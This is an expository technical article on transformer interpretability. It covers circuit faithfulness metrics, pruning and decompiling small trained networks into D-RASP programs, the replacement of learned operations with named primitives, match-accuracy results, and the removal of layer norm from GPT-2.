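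In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders tested the same indirect-object circuit in several ways. Its discoverers had ablated whole components by replacing their activations with means, and reported that the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the network's logit difference between the correct and incorrect names. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead, the score was substantially higher, and with one choice of token positions the median was well over 100 per cent. Using resampled activations instead of means lowered the scores. Some combinations of choices gave scores below zero, which means that the circuit gave the incorrect name a higher logit than the correct one. The number of sentences used to calculate the mean also affected the score.

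Another of their tests shows spoofing clearly. The circuit in question comes from the language model Pythia 2.8B and helps it recall whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. With every component replaced by its mean, the model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing among three sports. With resampled values, its accuracy was 0 per cent, because the second prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and its values therefore pointed to a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0 per cent with resampled values, but far more with means. (The researchers who found this circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to describe the whole computation, so the result does not refute them.)

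Miller and colleagues also examined the compiled Tracr network that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every input, so the connection seems unnecessary when its values are resampled from another input. It seems essential when they are replaced with zeros, which destroys the position information. Both results are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task.

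The same problem would arise in D-RASP if each position had its own learned constant. A removed connection could still pass on positional information, and the program might depend on position without containing the variable pos. Huang and colleagues avoid this by learning one constant per component and using it at every position. The change they describe from Li and Janson's method is small. Li and Janson used separate constants for different positions when they ablated single components, but when they searched for circuits, they also used one constant for all positions except the first, which they left unchanged because its value never depends on the input.

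A constant is also easy to write into a program as a bias. However, it is fitted to the network's outputs, and the fitting itself might create some of the program's agreement with the network.

### Learning which connections to keep

A network with four layers of four heads has 532 connections between components, too many to test every combination of cuts. ACDC, an older algorithm, tries cutting the connections one at a time and keeps each cut that raises the loss by less than a set amount. This doesn't work well with learned constants, because the best constants depend on which other connections remain, so they would need retraining for every trial cut. Huang and colleagues instead train all the keep-probabilities and constants together, using Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling method.

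Consider a single connection with keep-probability θ. Let L(1) be the KL divergence when the connection is intact and L(0) the divergence when the constant replaces it. The expected divergence is θ L(1) + (1 − θ) L(0), and its slope with respect to θ is L(1) − L(0). Measuring this slope directly would take two runs of the network for every connection. Uniform gradient sampling instead sends the receiving component a mixture,

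```
α × real value  +  (1 − α) × constant
```

where α is a random number between 0 and 1. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, then gives the slope L′(α). Averaged over all values of α, this slope is exactly the quantity needed:

```
∫ L′(α) dα  =  L(1) − L(0)      integrating from 0 to 1
```

For example, suppose L(α) = 0.4 × (1 − α)², so cutting the connection would raise L by 0.4. The slope is −0.6 at α = 0.25 and −0.2 at α = 0.75, and its average over the whole range is −0.4. With λ = 0.01, the total slope of the loss is −0.39, so raising θ lowers the loss and training will keep the connection.

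One backward pass gives the slopes for all mixed connections. The estimate is unbiased when only one connection is mixed, but several mixed connections can interfere. The method therefore mixes each connection with probability θ(1 − θ) and otherwise leaves it fully intact or replaces it fully. At θ = 0.5 a connection is mixed in a quarter of the runs, and at θ = 0.95 in fewer than 5 per cent. The constant vectors are trained only on runs in which they fully replace the real value, because a vector that works well in a mixture may work badly alone.

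Li and Janson advise against training the mixing coefficients themselves because they tend to settle at intermediate values, which rescale a component's output rather than keeping it unchanged or removing it.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, each training step uses twelve copies each of ten different strings, so that the same string is run with different random cuts. Training stops once every keep-probability has stayed outside the range of about 27 to 73 per cent for 1,000 steps, or after 5,000 steps if that comes first.

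Li and Janson compared their method with ACDC on the indirect-object task, using counterfactual values for both. Their method found a circuit with 385 of the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small and a KL divergence of 0.220. The smallest ACDC circuit with a similar divergence had about twice as many connections.

### From components to paths to products

Huang and colleagues prune in three stages, and the graph becomes more detailed at each one. The following example, adapted from theirs, is a network with two layers and one head per layer. Its graph has 32 connections at first. Suppose that ten remain after the first stage:

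```
head A (layer 1)    query: pos      key: pos      value: token
MLP A  (layer 1)    input: token, head A
head B (layer 2)    query: MLP A    key: MLP A    value: head A, MLP A
output              head B
```

The second layer's MLP has lost all its connections, so it disappears. Head A's value no longer includes pos, so every path that would have carried positions through that value disappears too.

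The second stage replaces components with paths. "Head A" becomes "token via A", since token is the only value that head A still averages. MLP A has two inputs, and the pipeline tries to split it into two smaller MLPs with one input each: M1, applied to token, and M2, applied to "token via A". The graph is now

```
head B    query: M1, M2    key: M1, M2    value: token via A, M1, M2
output    token via A and B,  M1 via B,  M2 via B
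```

with head A unchanged. Each of these paths has its own keep-probability, and training starts again with new constants. Suppose that only "M2 via B" survives at the output, so that head B needs only M2 as its value.

The third stage prunes the attention scores. Head B's query and key are each still a sum of two paths, M1 and M2, which gives four products: M1 with M1, M1 with M2, M2 with M1, and M2 with M2. Each product has its own select line, as in the exact rewriting. This stage can remove each product separately, whereas removing M1 from the query before this stage would have removed two at once.

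In this stage, zero can replace a removed product, so no learned constant is needed. If a constant replaces the key in a product, the product adds the same amount to every score in a row, and softmax cancels it. If a constant replaces the query, the product depends only on the key. This is the second form of select, b k(j), and the pipeline includes such a term for each key path, with its own keep-probability and learned vector b. Head B therefore starts the third stage with six terms (four products and two key-only terms), and head A starts with two.

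If the only terms left are pos with pos in head A and M2 with M2 in head B, the program is as follows, leaving out any bias:

```
1.  s1         = select(query = pos, key = pos)
2.  a1         = aggregate(s1, values = token)
3.  m2         = element-wise(a1)
4.  s2         = select(query = m2, key = m2)
5.  a2         = aggregate(s2, values = m2)
6.  scores     = project(a2)
7.  prediction = softmax(scores)
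```

Written out in full with split MLPs, the program for this network would have 132 lines, including 64 select lines for head B. The pipeline never has to build all 64, because most have been removed by the time it multiplies out the scores. The saving is much greater for the network with four layers of four heads, where the first stage works with 532 connections instead of 16 million lines, and one cut can remove thousands of lines.

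The disadvantage of pruning in stages is that the final program may not be the shortest possible. Each stage starts from what the previous one left, so if the first stage cuts a connection that would have allowed a shorter program, later stages can't restore it.

### Layer norm and biases

In the first stage, Huang and colleagues also learn the constants that make the layer norms linear, using the same loss as for the keep-probabilities and the replacement values. Every receiving point in the graph has its own constant, so the query, key and value of one head can have different ones.

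The match accuracy after the first stage therefore reflects two changes, the missing connections and the linear layer norms. To separate their effects, Huang and colleagues also pruned the networks while keeping their original layer norms. They used these runs only for comparison, not in the later stages.

The second stage adds a learned bias to the input of each receiving component. To find the contribution of each path, the pipeline runs a head separately on each of its value inputs. Including the head's own bias in every run would count it several times, so the pipeline sets that bias to zero and learns one for the receiving component instead. This learned bias also replaces the layer-norm offsets and the constants that the first stage substituted for connections. Unlike those constants, it is added no matter what else is pruned.

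The bias at the output becomes a line of the program, and it can be important. In the program for copying a string without repeated tokens, this bias favours EOS, so when the search for the next token finds nothing, the program predicts EOS and the copy ends.

### Choosing a penalty

The penalty λ determines how much agreement pruning gives up for a shorter program, and no single value suits every network. Huang and colleagues therefore prune each network many times. They first measure the match accuracy of a version without heads or MLPs, which can do little more than guess the next token from the current one. Then they divide the range between this baseline and 100 per cent into ten equal intervals and look for penalties that produce a result in each. With a baseline of 20 per cent, for instance, each interval is eight percentage points wide.

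The search uses the results so far to choose the next penalty. If λ = 0.01 gives a match accuracy above the target interval and λ = 0.04 gives one below it, the next run uses their geometric mean, 0.02. If all the runs so far are on the same side of the target, the search changes λ by a factor of five. It usually reaches its run limit before it has filled every interval.

Some runs have both more connections and lower match accuracy than others. The rest form a Pareto frontier, along which runs with fewer connections have lower match accuracy. Huang and colleagues take a few runs spread along this frontier and continue each into the second stage with several new penalties. They do the same for the third stage. The search can also use a negative penalty, which rewards keeping connections. If match accuracy stays below 70 per cent after the first stage even with a negative penalty, they give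 up on the network.

The final curve plots program length against match accuracy, and the selected program is the shortest one on it that passes the 90 per cent threshold. For both networks that find the most frequent letter, this is the three-line program.

### Accuracy and stability

Among the networks that could be decompiled, match accuracy averaged 93 per cent after component pruning and after path pruning, and 95 per cent after query-key pruning. These averages exclude the networks for which no program reached 90 per cent, so they do not measure how often pruning succeeds.

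Accuracy rises as more is removed, probably because each stage retrains the constants or biases, which can bring the pruned network closer to the original, and because Huang and colleagues continue only from the better runs. Two of the formal languages consist of correctly nested brackets, with a maximum depth of 2 in one and 12 in the other. For depth 12, the best match accuracy was slightly below the 90 per cent threshold after the first stage but passed it later. For depth 2, it was below the threshold after the MLP was split in the second stage and above it after the third. Rejecting every network that fell below the threshold at any stage would have excluded both languages.

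Different penalties could also lead to quite different programs for the same network, which would make choosing the shortest somewhat arbitrary. Huang and colleagues checked this for 21 networks by comparing all the runs with a match accuracy above 90 per cent. For 10 of the networks, every run gave the same program. For 17 (which include those 10), the graph from every run either contained the published graph or was contained in it. Even then, the graphs from two runs might not contain one another. For example, if the published graph has connections 1 and 2, one run might add connection 3 and another connection 4.

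For each of the remaining four networks, at least one run kept a connection that the published graph lacks and dropped one that it has, so two different sets of connections reproduced the network's answers well enough to pass. The runs are not fully independent, because several can continue from the same first-stage result and share its cuts, which may explain some of the similarity between programs.

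## How are learned operations replaced by primitives, and how much agreement is lost?

Pruning leaves a short program, but its matrices and MLPs still consist of learned numbers. In the program for the most frequent letter, line 2 at first contains a 30-by-30 table covering 26 letters and four special tokens. A reader has to inspect 900 entries to see that the table passes each letter's share on to that letter's logit, which would be obvious from a scaled identity matrix.

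Huang and colleagues first try to replace each remaining MLP with a named function, then each matrix with a named matrix. Finally, they simplify the matrices that still have their learned values. They check match accuracy at every step, but the drop they allow varies by step.

### Splitting the MLPs

In the second pruning stage, the pipeline tries to replace each MLP f(x, y) with a sum f1(x) + f2(y). Huang and colleagues found that this usually has little effect on match accuracy.

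However, a sum of this kind can't represent every function of two variables. In the even-`a` language, EOS may come next only after an even number of `a`s. The extracted program looks up the position of BOS and passes it to the MLP together with the current position. (BOS is not always at position 1, because the networks trained with random position offsets.) EOS is allowed if both positions are even or both are odd. If the MLP were a sum, the logit for EOS would have to satisfy

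```
f1(even) + f2(even) > 0        f1(even) + f2(odd)  < 0
f1(odd)  + f2(odd)  > 0        f1(odd)  + f2(even) < 0
```

The two sums on the left add up to the same total as the two on the right, but one total would have to be positive and the other negative, so no choice of f1 and f2 works.

Splitting failed for this network and for one other decompiled network, which copies strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens occurs twice. It worked on an earlier checkpoint of the copying network, saved after 3,300 training steps. The checkpoint's program uses two separate selectors to compare the current token and the one before it with earlier tokens, then adds the selectors' scores. In the final network, an MLP first combines three tokens into one variable. Both versions copy almost perfectly, so further training changed the algorithm without a visible change in performance.

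### Fitting a named function

The pipeline tries to replace the remaining MLPs one by one, starting in the first layer. For each, it collects 20,000 pairs (x, v), where x is the labelled input, such as a histogram of tokens, and v is the MLP's output in the network's unlabelled coordinates. It then tests each candidate function f in three steps:

1. Compute w = f(x) for all the samples.
2. Find the matrix C that makes C w as close as possible to v, by minimising the sum of squared errors ‖v − C w‖².
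3. Run the network with C f(x) in place of the MLP's output and measure match accuracy.

The second step has an exact solution, C = V W⁺, where the columns of V and W are the samples of v and w, and W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W. If the pipeline accepts f, it multiplies C into the matrices that follow, so the program contains f without a separate C. A line that projected v with matrix A now projects f(x) with matrix AC.

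The library has five functions for MLPs with one input:

| Primitive | What it returns | Result for (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| no change | the input itself | (0.6, 0.4) |
| sharpen | each entry to the power n, rescaled to add up to 1 | (0.69, 0.31) for n = 2 |
| harden | 1 for the largest entry, 0 for the others | (1, 0) |
| is pure | 1 for an entry above a cut-off; an extra last entry is 1 if there is none | (0, 0, 1) for a cut-off of 0.7 |
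| 0–1 balance | three entries: more 1s, more 0s, balanced | (0, 0.92, 0.08) for n = 0.05 |

The last primitive applies only to strings of 0s and 1s, and in the example the share of 0s is 0.6. A smaller exponent n moves the result closer to a plain yes or no. MLPs that could not be split have two other candidate primitives. One keeps a single input and ignores the rest. The other forms the Cartesian product, a variable with one entry for every combination of input entries.

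The pipeline tries "no change" first and accepts it if match accuracy is above 0.92. Otherwise it tests all the candidates, adds 0.01 to the score of "no change", and picks the candidate with the highest score. If that candidate scores below 0.90, the MLP keeps its learned function.

### Passing the test with the wrong function

A small invented case shows what this test can miss. Suppose an MLP receives the shares of two tokens and its output goes straight to their logits:

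| Input | MLP output | "Harden" | "No change", after fitting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.10, −0.10) |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.88, 0.12) |
| (0.2, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.02, 0.98) |

"Harden" reproduces the outputs exactly, with C equal to the identity matrix. For "no change", the best matrix is

```
C  =   1.74   −0.40
      −0.74    1.40
```

which leaves a total squared error of about 0.05. Even so, the larger output is the same as the MLP's in all three cases. "No change" therefore has a match accuracy of 100 per cent on these inputs, and the pipeline accepts it without ever trying "harden".

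The two functions can lead to different predictions. With "harden", the program predicts the first token if its share is above 0.5, whereas with "no change" and the fitted C the threshold is about 0.42. On the input (0.45, 0.55), the fitted version predicts the first token and "harden" predicts the second. If the MLP hardens its input, the replacement is wrong whenever the first token's share is between about 0.42 and 0.5, but it still passes as long as fewer than 8 per cent of test inputs lead to a mismatch.

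"No change" means that a matrix C can imitate the MLP well enough, not that the MLP did nothing. C can be large. With 30 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream, it has 7,680 entries. If the input is `token`, a vector with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, the fit can always be exact, because column j of C can store the MLP's output for token j. Several published programs project the same variable twice with different matrices, and one of the two lines is probably what remains of an MLP after a "no change" replacement.

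The Cartesian product is just as flexible when each input has a single 1, because it has a separate entry for every combination. The program for copying without repeated pairs uses it to combine three tokens, which gives 16³ = 4,096 entries for the numbers alone. A good fit shows that the MLP's output depends on these three tokens, but the learned matrices in the following lines determine what the program does with them.

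One program for finding the majority bit of each of three interleaved binary strings applies "is pure" to `token`, where "no change" would have had the same effect. Since `token` always has one entry equal to 1, "is pure" returns it unchanged, plus an extra zero. The 0.01 bonus for "no change" should have led to its selection. Perhaps the two tests used different random inputs and the difference in score was due to chance.

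When no function reaches 0.90, Huang and colleagues interpret the MLP by listing sample inputs beside their outputs. The pipeline also cannot name any later MLP that receives this one's output, because the later MLP no longer has a labelled input. If the unnamed MLP leads to the logits, the pipeline moves the matrices that follow it into the function, so that the function returns one number per token and the next line of the program is an identity matrix. Line 4 of the sorting program, for example, looks simple because the complicated part was moved into the function in line 3.

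### Naming the matrices

The second library contains matrices for select and project operations. Apart from two graded ones, they consist only of 0s and 1s before scaling:

| Primitive | Non-zero entries |
|---|---|
| zeros | none, so a selector gives every position the same score |
| diagonal | key equals query, or output equals input |
| shifted diagonal | the key is one or two places before the query |
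| every second or third | both key and query are multiples of 2 or 3 |
| to BOS, SEP or EOS | the column of that special token |
| decreasing or increasing | all; entries change steadily from the first key to the last |

For projections, the pipeline tries only zeros, "to EOS" and the diagonal. A shifted or graded matrix would be hard to interpret because tokens generally have no natural order.

The labels of the graded matrices can be misleading. The matrix labeled `k is last` has the entry (m − j + 1)/m for key j out of m, which is largest for the first key. One program uses it in a counting task, where the network receives two numbers such as 12 and 16 and must write 12 13 14 15 16. The matrix makes SEP attend to the smaller number, which comes first, as the formula implies but contrary to the label.

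Huang and colleagues multiply every matrix in the library by 10,000, so that softmax puts practically all the weight on the highest score. The learned matrices often have large entries too. In a version of the copying program with rounded matrices but no primitives, the entries reach about 300 in one selector and 100 in the other. When the highest score exceeds the next by 100, the runner-up's weight is only about e^(−100), so raising the gap to 10,000 makes no practical difference. But if a head spreads its attention over several positions, the scaled matrix can behave quite differently from the learned one.

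Special tokens often need their own rule. For example, after SEP, a copying program must find the beginning of the string instead of another SEP. When a matrix has a row for each token, the pipeline therefore chooses one primitive for ordinary tokens and another for special tokens. A selector matrix has ten candidate primitives, giving up to 100 pairs, and a projection has three, giving nine.

The method tries the pairs in a fixed order, beginning with zeros, and accepts the first one that keeps match accuracy above 0.95 times its value after pruning, even if a later pair would score higher. Suppose the pruned program has a match accuracy of 0.98, so the threshold is 0.931. If zeros give 0.94 and the diagonal would give 0.98, the method still chooses zeros.

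The pipeline then adjusts the matrices that still have learned values. It first trains them with a penalty on the size of their entries, which pushes unnecessary ones towards zero, and then with a penalty on each entry's distance from the nearest integer. If average match accuracy over ten training steps falls below 0.91 times the pruned score, training stops and the pipeline returns to the last version above this limit. Finally, it rounds all the entries of each matrix if match accuracy stays high enough.

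### A program made almost entirely of primitives

All these replacements worked especially well for copying a string without repeated tokens. Only the bias in line 6 of this program is a learned vector:

```
1.  s1         = select(query = pos, key = pos;  key == query − 1)
2.  a1         = aggregate(s1, values = token)
3.  s2         = select(query = token, key = a1;  key == query,
                        or key == BOS if the query is a special token)
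4.  a2         = aggregate(s2, values = token)
5.  scores     = project(a2, 10,000 × identity matrix; special tokens count 0)
6.  bias       = project(learned vector that favours EOS)
7.  prediction = softmax(scores + bias)
```

Lines 1 and 2 record the preceding token at every position. BOS has no predecessor, and since the first position can attend only to itself, it records BOS. For the input BOS 14 23 6 SEP, followed by the copy so far, this gives:

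| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| token | BOS | 14 | 23 | 6 | SEP | 14 | 23 | 6 |
| a1 | BOS | BOS | 14 | 23 | 6 | SEP | 14 | 23 |

From SEP onwards, lines 3 and 4 search a1 and return the token at the matching position:

| Current token | Value sought in a1 | Matching positions | Token found | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | BOS | 1 and 2 | half BOS, half 14 | 14 |
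| 14 | 14 | 3 | 23 | 23 |
| 23 | 23 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | SEP | EOS |

In the first row, 14 has a logit of about 5,000 and BOS counts 0. In the last row, the search finds only SEP, which also counts 0, so the small bias towards EOS determines the output. In the other rows, the bias is far too weak to change the output.

In *Decompiling Transformers*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues call this mechanism a classic "induction head", an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves what came next. The search always works because no token occurs twice in the string, so the program is correct on every valid input that fits within the network's maximum length.

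### Scores before and after

Most programs keep more learned operations than this one. In the programs that Huang and colleagues publish, most selectors still use learned matrices. Only three lines apply a named function in place of an MLP, while ten apply a learned function. These counts leave out MLPs replaced by "no change", which have no line of their own. People have to interpret the learned parts from heat maps and sample inputs.

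The paper's appendices give scores for 22 programs, once after pruning and once after all the replacements and rounding:

| Task | Layers | Task accuracy | Match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| most frequent letter | 1 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| most frequent letter | 4 | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.98 → 1.00 |
| three interleaved majorities | 2 | 0.89 → 0.77 | 0.92 → 0.80 |
| three interleaved majorities | 4 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
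| counting | 1 | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.90 → 0.92 |
| counting | 2 | 0.94 → 0.86 | 0.94 → 0.86 |
| sorting | 1 | 0.95 → 0.90 | 0.95 → 0.90 |
| copying, no repeated token | 2 | 0.93 → 1.00 | 0.92 → 0.94 |
| copying, no repeated pair | 2 | 0.95 → 0.92 | 0.94 → 0.91 |
| the same, earlier checkpoint | 2 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| copying backwards | 2 | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.96 → 0.95 |
| copying backwards | 4 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.97 → 0.98 |
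| brackets, depth up to 4 | 1 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.99 |
| brackets, depth up to 12 | 4 | 0.92 → 1.00 | 0.92 → 0.99 |
| 0s, 1s, 0s, 1s in blocks | 2 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 1.00 → 0.98 |
| seven other tasks | 1 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

Match accuracy fell for seven programs, rose for six and stayed the same for nine. The average over all 22 fell only from 97.0 to 96.2 per cent, but the two-layer programs for counting and interleaved majorities lost 8 and 12 percentage points. Both had passed the 90 per cent threshold after pruning but ended well below it.

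The two-layer counting network was right on 99.8 per cent of inputs, averaged over the three length ranges tested, and the interleaved-majority network on 97.1 per cent. The final programs were less accurate by about 14 and 20 percentage points respectively. These gaps are as large as the shares of inputs on which the program and network disagreed, so nearly every disagreement must be on an input that the network got right and the program got wrong.

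### How the tolerances add up

The pipeline allows these losses because the tests for matrices compare each version with the pruned program instead of applying the 90 per cent threshold again. The lowest acceptable score therefore depends on the score after pruning:

| Match accuracy after pruning | Limit for matrix primitives (× 0.95) | Limit for rounding (× 0.91) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.950 | 0.910 |
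| 0.94 | 0.893 | 0.855 |
| 0.92 | 0.874 | 0.837 |
| 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.819 |

A program that only just passes after pruning can end up at 82 per cent agreement. A program must start at 98.9 per cent or more (0.90/0.91) to be certain of staying above 90 per cent. The limits for MLPs are instead fixed at 0.90 and 0.92, so a program can lose up to ten percentage points when an MLP is replaced if it starts with perfect agreement, but none if it starts at 0.90.

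The counting program finished at 0.86, just above its rounding limit of 0.855. The program for interleaved majorities finished at 0.80, below its limit of 0.837, so the stated tolerances don't fully explain its loss. If the rounding limit applied to a score that had already fallen by 5 per cent, it would be 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.91 = 0.795, and the program would meet it. But Huang and colleagues define both limits relative to the pruned score.

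Only one of this program's 13 selector and projection matrices comes from the library, so replacing matrices with library primitives can't account for much of the change unless that one replacement lowered agreement a lot. Two MLP replacements and the adjustment of the other 12 matrices may also have contributed, but the published scores don't separate the effects of these steps. For the same task, the program from the four-layer network has seven lines instead of 20, and its match accuracy stayed at 0.97.

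### Training towards the right answer

During pruning, the loss measures how far the program's output distribution is from the network's. When the pipeline adjusts the remaining matrices, it uses the original task loss instead, which measures how far the program's output is from the correct answer. If the network makes a mistake on some input, this adjustment pushes the program away from that mistake, although the pruning loss had pushed the program towards it. Match accuracy still determines when training must stop, but the pipeline doesn't train the matrices to increase it.

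In the program for brackets up to depth 12, no library primitive replaced any of the five learned selector and projection matrices or either of the two MLPs. Yet during the replacement step, the program's task accuracy rose from 0.92 to 1.00 and its match accuracy from 0.92 to 0.99. The improvement probably came from training on correct answers, since the final program contains no named replacement that could explain it.

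Here, making the program more correct also brought it closer to the network, because the network was right about 99 per cent of the time. But if a network makes many mistakes, the same training could make the program better at the task but less faithful to the network. Using the KL divergence from the network in this step, as in pruning, would avoid this conflict.

### The copying program's inconsistent scores

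If a program is always right, its match accuracy must equal the network's task accuracy on the same inputs. Twelve of the 22 final programs have a task accuracy of 1.00, and for 11 of them the two figures agree after rounding. The table shows four of these and the exception, with the network's accuracy averaged equally over the three length ranges:

| Program | Network's accuracy by length (up to 50, 51–100, 101–150) | Average | Program's match accuracy |
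|---|---|---|---|
| most frequent letter, 1 layer | 100.0, 99.7, 98.4% | 99.4% | 0.99 |
| most frequent letter, 4 layers | 100.0, 100.0, 99.7% | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| brackets, depth up to 4 | 100.0, 100.0, 98.3% | 99.4% | 0.99 |
| brackets, depth up to 12 | 100.0, 100.0, 97.4% | 99.1% | 0.99 |
| copying, no repeated token | 100.0, 100.0, 99.1% | 99.7% | 0.94 |

Only the copying program's final scores fall outside the bounds on match accuracy. They imply that the network is right on only 93 to 95 per cent of strings, which conflicts with its measured accuracy. The scores before replacement, 0.93 for task accuracy and 0.92 for match accuracy, are compatible with that measurement.

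The two-layer program for copying backwards also falls outside the bounds before and after replacement, but by less than one percentage point, which sampling error could explain. The gap for the copying program is at least four points, even allowing for rounding, and Huang and colleagues do not explain it where they report the scores.

Bakalova writes that this program and three others retain more than 90 per cent of the original model's performance, which is true of this program by either task accuracy or match accuracy. The difference between the two measures matters more for predicting the network's behaviour. If the reported accuracies are correct, the program mispredicts the network's output on about 6 per cent of strings, while the network itself gets the task wrong on less than 1 per cent.

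## Which networks cannot be decompiled, and what do the mismatches reveal?

For many of the networks that Huang and colleagues trained, no pruned version reached a match accuracy of 90 per cent. Success depended strongly on length generalisation. The researchers trained every network on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested it on strings of up to 150. A network counts as generalising here if it is right on at least 90 per cent of strings with 101 to 150 tokens.

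| | Number of tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| algorithmic tasks, at least one network generalises | 8 | 8 |
| algorithmic tasks, no network generalises | 3 | 0 |
| formal languages, network generalises | 14 | 9 |
| formal languages, network does not generalise | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks in the second row are copying a string with repeated tokens, adding numbers, and deciding whether the number of 1s is even.

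For some tasks, Huang and colleagues also tested other architectures and networks saved partway through training. Of the resulting 31 networks on algorithmic tasks, the pipeline decompiled all 13 that generalise and none of the 18 that do not. Architecture mattered much less than whether a network generalises. Two of the counting networks have one layer, four heads and 256 dimensions, and differ only in their learning rate. The one trained at 0.0001 was right on 94.8 per cent of the longest strings and yielded a program, while the one trained at 0.001 got them all wrong and yielded none.

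This pattern fits the RASP length generalisation conjecture from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* According to the conjecture, if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also solve longer ones. Earlier tests compared tasks by checking whether such a program existed and whether networks generalised. Decompilation can show whether a network that generalises contains such a program.

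### A link that is partly built into the test

If a program is always right, its match accuracy equals the network's task accuracy. The pipeline measures match accuracy on strings of up to 150 tokens, so when a network fails on most long strings, even a program that is always right can't pass the threshold. The table shows the match accuracy such a program would have for six networks, assuming the three length ranges are equally common.

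| Network | Accuracy by length (up to 50, 51–100, 101–150) | Match accuracy of a perfect program | Decompiled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| counting, learning rate 0.0001 | 100.0, 100.0, 94.8% | 98% | yes |
| counting, learning rate 0.001 | 100.0, 24.0, 0.0% | 41% | no |
| copying backwards, 2 layers, 4 heads | 100.0, 40.7, 0.0% | 47% | no |
| three interleaved majorities, 2 layers, 64 dimensions | 100.0, 74.0, 19.5% | 65% | no |
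| copying, no repeated token, after 1,400 training steps | 99.9, 99.2, 81.0% | 93% | no |
| Tomita 3 | 100.0, 97.6, 88.3% | 95% | no |

(The seven Tomita languages are a standard set of test languages over 0 and 1. Tomita 3 forbids an odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s.)

Across both kinds of task, 21 networks do not generalise, and for 19 of them the limit is below 90 per cent. A program could pass the test on these networks only by reproducing many of their mistakes. That is possible in principle, since a mistake can have a simple cause, such as a selector that works only for the first 50 positions. But it is harder than matching a network that generalises, for which the correct algorithm is enough.

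The last two rows of the table are the exceptions. The copying network is especially informative because a short program for its task is already known. The seven-line program extracted from the fully trained version is correct on every valid input, so it would match the 1,400-step version on about 93 per cent of strings, which is above the 90 per cent threshold. But the pipeline can only build programs from the network's own parts, and the parts of the 1,400-step version did not yield a short program that met the threshold.

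### Networks that depend on layer norm

Five formal-language networks are exceptions in the opposite direction. They could not be decompiled, although they generalise and were right on 100.0 per cent of strings in every length range.

| Language | Strings it contains | What a program has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita 4 | no three 0s in a row | whether the last two tokens were both 0 |
| brackets, depth up to 3 | correctly nested brackets | how many brackets are open |
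| (aaaa)\* | only `a`s, in a multiple of four | the distance from BOS |
| (abab)\* | `abab` repeated any number of times | the distance from BOS and the current token |
| {0,1,2}\*02\* | the last symbol other than 2 is a 0 | the most recent symbol other than 2 |

The pipeline failed on all five at the first stage, where it replaces the standard deviation in each layer norm with a constant. Dividing by the real standard deviation removes differences in scale, so the vectors (0.02, −0.02) and (2, −2) both become (1, −1). With a constant divisor, the second vector stays a hundred times as large as the first. This could matter for brackets, because if a head averages over all positions so far, one open bracket contributes 1/10 to the average after ten tokens but only 1/150 after 150. Layer norm can't compensate for this shrinkage if its divisor is constant. But Huang and colleagues do not establish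 what layer norm does in these five networks, and the bracket networks for depths 2, 4 and 12 yielded programs without it.

None of the five languages needs a long program. For Tomita 4, six lines are enough:

```
1. s1         = select(query = pos, key = pos;  key == query − 1)
2. a1         = aggregate(s1, values = token)
3. scores1    = project(token;  a 0 lowers the logit of 0 by 1)
4. scores2    = project(a1;     a 0 lowers the logit of 0 by 1)
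5. bias       = project(1.5 for 0;  1 for 1 and EOS;  −1 for other tokens)
6. prediction = sigmoid(scores1 + scores2 + bias)
```

The logit of 0 is 1.5 if neither of the last two tokens is a 0, 0.5 if one is, and −0.5 if both are, so the program forbids a third consecutive 0. For brackets up to depth 3, the published four-line program for depth 4 works if its threshold is changed from four open brackets to three. For (aaaa)\*, the five-line program for an even number of `a`s works if its element-wise operation checks for multiples of four instead of two. Since all five networks are practically always right, correct programs like these would match the networks almost perfectly.

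Huang and colleagues kept only one network for each formal language, so the failures concern those networks, not the languages. Another network for depth 3 might have been easier to decompile. The networks for depths 2 and 3 are the same size and differ only in learning rate.

They also mention that the pipeline could not decompile a network trained on a flip-flop language, which requires recalling the most recently stored bit. They connect this failure to a theoretical result that C-RASP can't represent the language. The last language in the table requires similar recall. D-RASP can provide it using pos, which the fragment equivalent to C-RASP leaves out. One selector favours later positions and another strongly penalises 2s, so together they select the latest symbol that is not a 2.

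Huang and colleagues tested whether layer norm was the only obstacle by pruning the connections of every network that failed this stage, with the original layer norms in place. Most still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90 per cent, so keeping layer norm would not have produced short programs for them by this method. The runs included six generalising networks, probably the five above and the depth-12 bracket network, which passed only at a later stage.

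### Removing layer norm from GPT-2

Huang and colleagues base their assumption about layer norm partly on work with larger models. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the input-dependent scaling from all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They too replaced the standard deviation with a constant, but gradually, retraining the model's weights as they went. Removing every layer norm at once damaged the models beyond repair, so they removed one, trained until the loss settled, and moved on to the next, starting with those before the MLPs. They also added a loss term that encouraged the standard deviation to be similar at every position, which makes a constant a better substitute.

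The table gives the average loss on held-out web text, where lower is better. The models in the third column had the same amount of extra training but kept their layer norms.

| Model | Original | Extra training, layer norm kept | Extra training, layer norm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
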